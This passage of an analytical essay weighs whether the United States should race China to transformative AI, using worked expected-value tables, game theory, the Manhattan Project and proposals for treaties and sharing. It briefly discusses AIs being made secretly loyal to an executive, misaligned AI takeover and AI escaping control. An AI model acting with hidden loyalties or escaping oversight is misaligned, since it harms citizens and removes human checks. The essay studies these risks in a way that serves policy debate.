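If Alexander is right, the United States may be racing to build transformative AI before China has even started trying. Aschenbrenner had already predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would join the race once it saw AI replacing software engineers and earning huge revenues. But an American sprint would bring that moment closer, so his prediction is also a reason not to sprint.

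### Once a few people control the AI

Every check on an American president depends on other people. Judges need officials who will carry out their rulings, and a president who refuses to leave office needs soldiers who will protect him. If AI systems do the work of both officials and soldiers, their commander may be able to ignore everybody else. Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button" of a drone army, and says some safeguards are already weakening in some democracies. Existing law also has gaps. He thinks the US government could probably record every public conversation without violating the Constitution, and that AI could then work out the loyalties of most citizens.

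One reader of the LessWrong question argued that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, so democratic checks would stop working. Another replied that such a group could hardly form, because it would need many talented researchers who were willing to do something obviously evil and illegal, and who trusted each other not to talk or to cut each other out. The first reader answered that AIs might be doing the research by then, and that a chief executive could order them to make their successors secretly loyal to him. The need for many accomplices is therefore a good safeguard while AI companies still depend on large human staffs, but it weakens as they automate their own work.

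A defender of the American side expected private engineers, rather than the president, to shape American AI. Critics doubted the government would allow this, just as it wouldn't have let a private company keep the first nuclear bomb. But if an AI company did keep control, its executives would be another small group that nobody had elected.

Some differences between the countries could survive. People who grew up under the rule of law may be more reluctant to abolish it, although a few leaders of a secret project aren't a random sample of their compatriots. Safety work that an open society had already done would still protect everyone. Courts and elections would survive only if someone had built them into the system beforehand, for example by making the AI refuse military orders that Congress had not approved. Amodei suggests oversight by branches of government other than the executive and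 wants strict limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. Aschenbrenner expects a "terrible temptation" to use the power to crush dissent. He hopes Americans will rely on the wisdom of the men who framed their constitution, but doesn't explain what would make them do so.

The size of the values gap depends heavily on how likely checks on power are to survive an American victory. Suppose that a future in which they survive is worth 1, that they have a 5% chance of surviving a Chinese victory, and that rule by a small group would be equally good or bad in either country. The table shows the gap for different chances that they survive an American victory.

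| Chance that checks survive an American victory | Gap if rule by a small group is worth 0.5 | Gap if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.42 | 0.71 |

The first worked example required a gap of 0.48. Even very durable American institutions don't produce a gap that large if rule by a small group would be half as good as a free future. They easily do if such rule would be much worse, but then a small group taking over at home is also a very serious danger. Raising the chance that American checks on power survive from 40% to 60% would add 0.16 to the value of an American victory in the last column. Strengthening those checks is worthwhile whether or not the United States races, and racing may make it harder by leaving legislators less time.

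### A longer or a shorter lead

Asking whose AI would be better suggests that someone can choose between an American AI and a Chinese one. According to one reply to the 2025 post, people almost never face that choice. A more realistic choice is whether Chinese AI follows American AI by 6 to 12 months or by 3 to 6 months.

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the United States led China in AI by "at least several months", though it called such estimates uncertain. It thought the United States and its allies could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months. The lead in computing power was much larger. Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, was on course to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2025, Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, and that this was equivalent to a lead of one to two years.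 Anthropic says the gap is smaller in models than in chips because Chinese developers get round export controls and copy American models by training on their answers.

A longer lead might make the difference between lasting control and a world in which both countries have transformative AI, but only if the shorter lead would have been too short and the longer one is enough. Suppose the lead needed for lasting control is equally likely to be any length up to three years. Extending the lead from 6 to 12 months then raises the chance that it is enough from 17% to 33%. If American control is worth 1 and a world shared with China is worth 0.75, the extension adds only 0.04. Someone who thought the choice was between an American victory and a Chinese one worth 0.5 would expect to gain 0.5, twelve times as much. If the chance of disaster was already 10%, the extension would justify raising it by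 at most 4.5 percentage points. Someone who preferred a shared world to American domination would not have this reason to want a longer lead.

Anthropic rejects the idea that one side will conclusively win, and expects the contest to continue. This undermines the strongest reason for racing, which is that whoever builds transformative AI first will determine the long-run future. More ordinary reasons to want a lead remain, such as military strength and influence over international rules.

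The other benefit of a lead is time. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States might need to pause for six months in the middle of very rapid progress to make its AI safe. With a two-year lead it could do this, but with a two-month lead he expects it to rush ahead without caution. A simple calculation supports him. It assumes that estimates of the lead are typically wrong by six months in either direction, following a normal distribution, that the values gap is 0.5, and that the chance of disaster without a pause is 20%. The table shows how much a three-month pause would have to reduce that chance to be worthwhile.

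| Estimated lead | Chance of finishing first without a pause | Chance with a pause | Reduction in disaster needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 50% | 10 |
| 6 months | 84% | 69% | 7 |
| 12 months | 98% | 93% | 2 |
| 18 months | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.2 |

With a lead of six months, the pause would have to cut the chance of disaster from 20% to about 13%, but with a lead of a year, a cut to about 18% would be enough. These figures probably exaggerate the downside of a pause because they are based on the assumption that whoever finishes first, even by a week, controls everything. A lead doesn't improve safety unless the country uses it, so a country that kept all 18 months in reserve would run the same 20% risk as one with no lead.

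A country can lengthen its lead without racing, for example by restricting its rival's access to chips. Chhabra (2025), representing Anthropic, testified to the US Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important controllable factor that could let China catch up. Alexander estimates that the American safety rules under discussion in 2025 would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. He estimates that selling China advanced chips freely could reduce it to about twofold.

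If the lead grows by one to two years with each tenfold increase in the advantage, a 2% increase in cost shortens it by three to six days. A fall in the advantage from tenfold to twofold shortens it by 8 to 17 months. Since Alexander wrote, the United States has relaxed its controls on the H200 chip, and only China's refusal to buy it has limited the effect. Someone who wants a longer lead should therefore worry much more about chips than about safety rules. Some safety rules might lengthen the lead, because the security that keeps an AI from escaping also makes the AI harder for Chinese spies to steal.

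Chip controls have risks of their own. A rival that sees itself falling permanently behind may sabotage the leader's data centres, and Aschenbrenner expects both sides to be tempted to strike first. But the controls don't require American companies to be less careful, so imposing them isn't racing in the sense that matters here. Speed may not lengthen the lead much anyway. The June 2026 post observes that if Chinese developers stay close by copying American models, faster American progress speeds them up too. The gap in months might then stay the same while both countries reached dangerous AI sooner.

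## When both sides accept the argument, and when they could share

The argument for racing is the same whichever side uses it. A Chinese official who thinks Americans would fill the future with the wrong things can swap the names in the six premises and conclude that China must hurry. He and his American counterpart may both reason correctly from what they value, and each may be right that the other's victory would be worse by his own values.

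In the first worked example, a side that raced while its rival held back raised its chance of winning from 50% to 70% and the chance of disaster from 10% to 20%. Suppose that if both race, the odds return to even and the chance of disaster rises to 30%. Suppose also that each side puts the values gap at 0.6. The table gives the expected value to one side, by its own standards.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
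|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Race | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Racing is better by about 0.03 whatever the rival does. But if both sides race, each gets 0.49 instead of 0.63, so each loses more than a fifth of the value it could have had. With these forecasts, the same thing happens for any gap between 0.48 and 2.

### A theory that defeats itself

The philosopher Derek Parfit studied cases like this one in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He calls a theory about what to do *directly collectively self-defeating* if it is certain that, when everyone in a group successfully follows it, the aims it gives each person are achieved less well than if no one had. His standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which police separately question two people about a joint crime. If both keep silent, each gets 2 years in prison, and if both confess, each gets 10. If only one confesses, that person goes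 free and the other gets 12. Each serves two years less by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves eight years more than if both had kept silent.

This can happen only if the theory gives different people different aims. If two people share an aim and together achieve it as well as possible, neither could have done better by acting differently, so both have followed the theory. Rivals who want what is best for the world, rather than for themselves, still face the problem if they disagree about what is best, because a world shaped by liberal values and a world shaped by socialist ones are different aims.

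A true dilemma also requires that neither side's choice affects the other's. Parfit therefore doubts that the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, a common example in his day, was a true dilemma. He grants that secret research might fit. But each country could see which weapons the other was producing and deploying, and both faced similar decisions repeatedly, so restraint by one might lead to later restraint by the other. It was therefore unclear that building more weapons was better for either.

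AI developers also make such decisions repeatedly, and foreign governments can see large data centres. But if the first side to build transformative AI can determine the long-run future, there will be a last round, and both sides know in advance that the loser will be unable to reward restraint or punish a breach afterwards.

### Reasons to think that nobody wins

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks the situation is worse than an arms race. He calls it a *suicide race* in *The Hopium Wars*, his 2024 essay against the entente, because both sides would lose massively if either finished, as in Grace's game of that name. He believes AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He repeated the charge in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* that November, after a US commission advised Congress to fund a national programme to build AGI.

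If Tegmark is right, holding back is always best, as in Grace's game, and neither side needs a treaty. He expects each country to regulate AI for its own sake, as it regulates drugs and aircraft, while developing "tool AI" that people can control and use for specific goals as fast as it can. Developers of anything more powerful would first have to quantify its safety, as makers of jet engines do. All of this depends on his forecast. One reader of the essay suggested that the real disagreement is over whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule.

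Grace makes a weaker claim that is easier to defend. In a 2023 TIME article, she compared AI developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by stepping carefully, but one reasons that he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* describes several cities, each trying to pull a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. A horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. In this version of the story, people are fairly confident that the horses contain agents of some sort, but not at all confident that those agents are loyal. The question is whether knowing that other cities are pulling in their horses is a good enough reason to want the biggest one in your own town square.

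How hard the neighbours pull on their Trojan horses is no evidence of what is inside. But the analogy makes caution look safer than it is. Soldiers hidden in a neighbour's horse would attack only that neighbour's city, whereas an AI that escaped a rival's control would threaten everyone. A country that chooses not to build transformative AI is therefore still exposed to the danger from its rivals' AI.

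Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue from the racers' own assumptions. Suppose superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care above all about survival. A rival that sees the United States getting close then has a strong reason to attack its data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk:

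- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it.
- It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely because the project would be so large.
- Its rivals might expect to win themselves, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

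The same assumptions make it more likely that a state will lose control of its own AI. Rivals would see a gradual advantage coming and would match it or stop it, so the advantage is decisive only if capability jumps very quickly. A quick jump also leaves the least time to improve methods of controlling AI. The few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could also overpower their fellow citizens. A defender of racing can avoid these conclusions by claiming that AI will bring a smaller advantage, but then there is less reason to race.

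Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, that its prize is less certain, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much lower risk.

To support the first claim, they list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, deliberate misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would prevent only the takeover. If each had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 23%. Racing also makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a system is dangerous, which helps only if someone can stop when the tests show that it is. And if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation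 of AI.

Their second claim is that a winner might need to be many generations ahead, rather than one, to dominate its rivals. Theft, copying and sabotage can all prevent such a lead.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these claims as changes to a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the original game, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. The extra dangers lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, and doubts about the prize lower the payoff from 4 to 3 for a side that races alone.

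Racing then gains nothing if the rival holds back, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. A side with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction may be much worse than losing to a rival. But with this ranking, their case depends on the third claim, that a side can influence whether its rival races.

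### If the rival will race anyway

According to Mateusz, supporters of racing usually claim that China would race regardless of what the United States did. In that case, much of the danger already exists, and holding back mainly gives the rival a better chance of winning. This argument is correct in the example with a values gap of 0.6, where racing against a rival who is certain to race gives 0.49 and holding back gives 0.46.

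Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. In 2025 they argued that a race had not yet begun, since governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, talented people still moved between countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. They warned that a country that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race too.

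A side needs only modest influence over its rival to make holding back worthwhile. In the example, a side gains 0.026 by racing and loses 0.166 if its rival races. Holding back is therefore better if racing would raise the chance that the rival races by more than about 16 percentage points. An American who thinks China is 60% likely to race if the United States holds back, and 80% likely if it doesn't, should favour holding back. If she puts the first figure at 75% instead, she should favour racing. In both cases she thinks China will probably race anyway, so that belief alone doesn't settle whether the United States should race.

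Katzke and Futerman think states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each does best by copying the other, as in Grace's safety-or-suicide race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

The requirement is so low because racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would have to be 50% sure the other would hold back, and if it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint depends on the values gap and the chance of disaster, so calling the situation a trust dilemma doesn't settle the original disagreement.

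Katzke and Futerman also give an example of how a state might decide to build superintelligence. In the example, the United States thinks its own project has a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival, and that there is a 20% chance China will build superintelligence if the United States abstains. It considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. But if Chinese domination would be less than half as bad as extinction, and China could keep control of its AI, the United States would do better to abstain.

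### The Manhattan Project

Scientists have raced a rival with terrible values before. Fear of a German atomic bomb led many of them to join the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build one first. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined its Los Alamos laboratory in January 1944. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he says he worked on the bomb only because he feared the Germans. He wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using one.

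In March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was staying. According to *Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 article *Leaving the bomb project*, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. They were America's allies, and thousands of them were dying every day fighting the Germans. When it became clear towards the end of the year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren's *Retrospective* describes him as the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

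Rotblat later described why other scientists who had feared a German bomb stayed on the project. Most often, they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientific community had no moral scruples about the work and was content to let others decide how to use it. Doubters also had trouble finding each other. The head of security at Los Alamos had a file that falsely portrayed Rotblat as a Soviet spy. He admitted that the file was worthless, but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving.

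Rotblat was describing other people's motives forty years later, and the war with Japan was a serious reason to continue, so his account doesn't prove that his colleagues were insincere about Germany. But the project outlasted the fear that had brought many of them to it. An AI company or government that says it is racing only because of its rival may mean it, and still find new reasons to continue if the rival stops.

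None of this means that starting the project was a mistake. Rotblat could not guarantee that he would act differently if the same situation arose. But even some people in the project thought that beating the Nazis did not justify every risk. Discussing the possibility that the first test would destroy the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. In the terms of the worked examples, he put the values gap below 1 even for a Nazi victory.

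### Splitting the future

Rivals could also agree to share the benefits of AI instead of competing for all of them. Suppose two rivals have even odds of winning, and each values its own victory at 1 and either a disaster or the other's victory at 0. The chance of disaster is 0.20 if they race and 0.10 if they share. Racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to each side.

If value rises in proportion to resources, half the resources give half the value, and sharing is worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. A guaranteed half is then worth the same as an even chance of everything, so sharing beats racing only because it lowers the risk of disaster. If half the resources are enough for 95% of the value, sharing is worth about 0.86, more than twice as much as racing.

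The two sides will find it harder to agree on a split if one is more likely to win. Suppose one side has a 70% chance, so that racing is worth 0.56 to it and 0.24 to its rival. If value is proportional to resources, the stronger side needs at least 62% of them and the weaker side at least 27%, which leaves 11% to bargain over. But if both sides believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 62% and they cannot agree. If instead half the resources give 95% of the value, both will still accept an equal split.

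It is therefore crucial whether people's values are easy to satisfy in this way. Forethought describes *moral trade*, in which people trade because they think it will improve the world. For example, Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a much larger scale, people with common-sense ideas of a good life might take the Milky Way, while a smaller group who want to maximise total happiness take every other reachable galaxy. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

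Groups can also trade because they prefer different places, or because they differ in how patient they are or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes they can use the same resources to satisfy both sets of values. If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, they might agree to create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a *hybrid good*.

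Trade is much less promising if each group wants as much as possible of one thing. Groups with similar values may have the least to offer each other. Two people who worship different gods cannot combine their worship, but either might make a good bargain with an environmentalist. Governments that each want the whole world to adopt their own system face the same problem as the worshippers. A government that mainly wants to stay in power at home needs far less, so a rival could more easily satisfy it, though this might harm its citizens.

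Rivals may also find it easier to make a deal before they become rich, while a modest share can still satisfy them. Once they are very rich, they may care mostly about wants that have no limit.

### Threats

In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that people will use threats in bargaining. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

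Threats that people do carry out could be worse, because some harms may take far fewer resources to produce than equally large benefits. Suppose someone uses 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit does 20 times as much harm as the good it could have done. If this takes 0.20 from the value of the future for each side, the value of sharing falls from 0.45 to 0.27 in the proportional case, which is worse than racing. In the case where half the resources give 95% of the value, it falls from 0.86 to 0.68, which is still much better than racing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sharing, since rivals who race can also threaten each other.

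Forethought is unsure whether all sides would accept a legal system that prevented threats, or whether it would last. A majority might also ban what a minority values most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to most rich countries' ban on MDMA, which a hedonist might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. A deal between two governments would also leave most of the world's people without a say.

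### What a deal would need

Parfit divides solutions to these dilemmas into political and psychological ones. Political solutions make the harmful choice impossible or penalize it. Psychological solutions change people, for example by making them trustworthy enough to keep a promise as long as others make the same one. Governments that fear each other will probably need political solutions first.

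Each side must be able to check that the other is keeping the agreement. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could provide further evidence. But it is difficult to show inspectors enough to confirm that a country is complying without revealing its military secrets.

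A treaty on AI in general would probably fail because armies and businesses use much the same systems. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish from other AI work, and no economy would depend on a superintelligence until someone built one. But such a project could become hard to distinguish if developers learned to train the system across many small sites or with much less computing power.

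Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would hardly be necessary, because a rational state would not want to cheat if it trusted its rival. This is true only if racing while the rival holds back is worse for a state than both holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply even to small violations. They say there are few concrete proposals, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

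Sharing creates a harder problem than a joint pause, because one side may pull ahead and then refuse to share. Once that side has an aligned AI and its rival can no longer resist, its gain from taking everything instead of half depends on its values. On a scale where having everything is worth 1, it gains 0.50 if value is proportional to resources, but only 0.05 if half the resources give 95% of the value. Values that are easy to satisfy therefore make a deal both more attractive and easier to keep. Forethought expects that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, but the rivals would have to trust each other until they had built it.

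Each side could also threaten to sabotage any project that goes too far. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors call this "mutually assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it might buy time, but they doubt it would last, because better algorithms could eventually make large data centres unnecessary. If data centres became secure against hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and a country might fire them because it wrongly believed its rival was breaking the rules. The threat would also be useless once one side was strong enough to ignore it.

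In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Dung is a co-author, so the paper is not fully independent of *Against racing to AGI*.

### The calls and talks of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside both companies could help each trust the other, but they would not reassure either company about a Chinese competitor.

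On 25 September, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. Axios and Reuters reported that the next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would not let either country inspect the other's data centres, or make a country that had pulled ahead share its gains.
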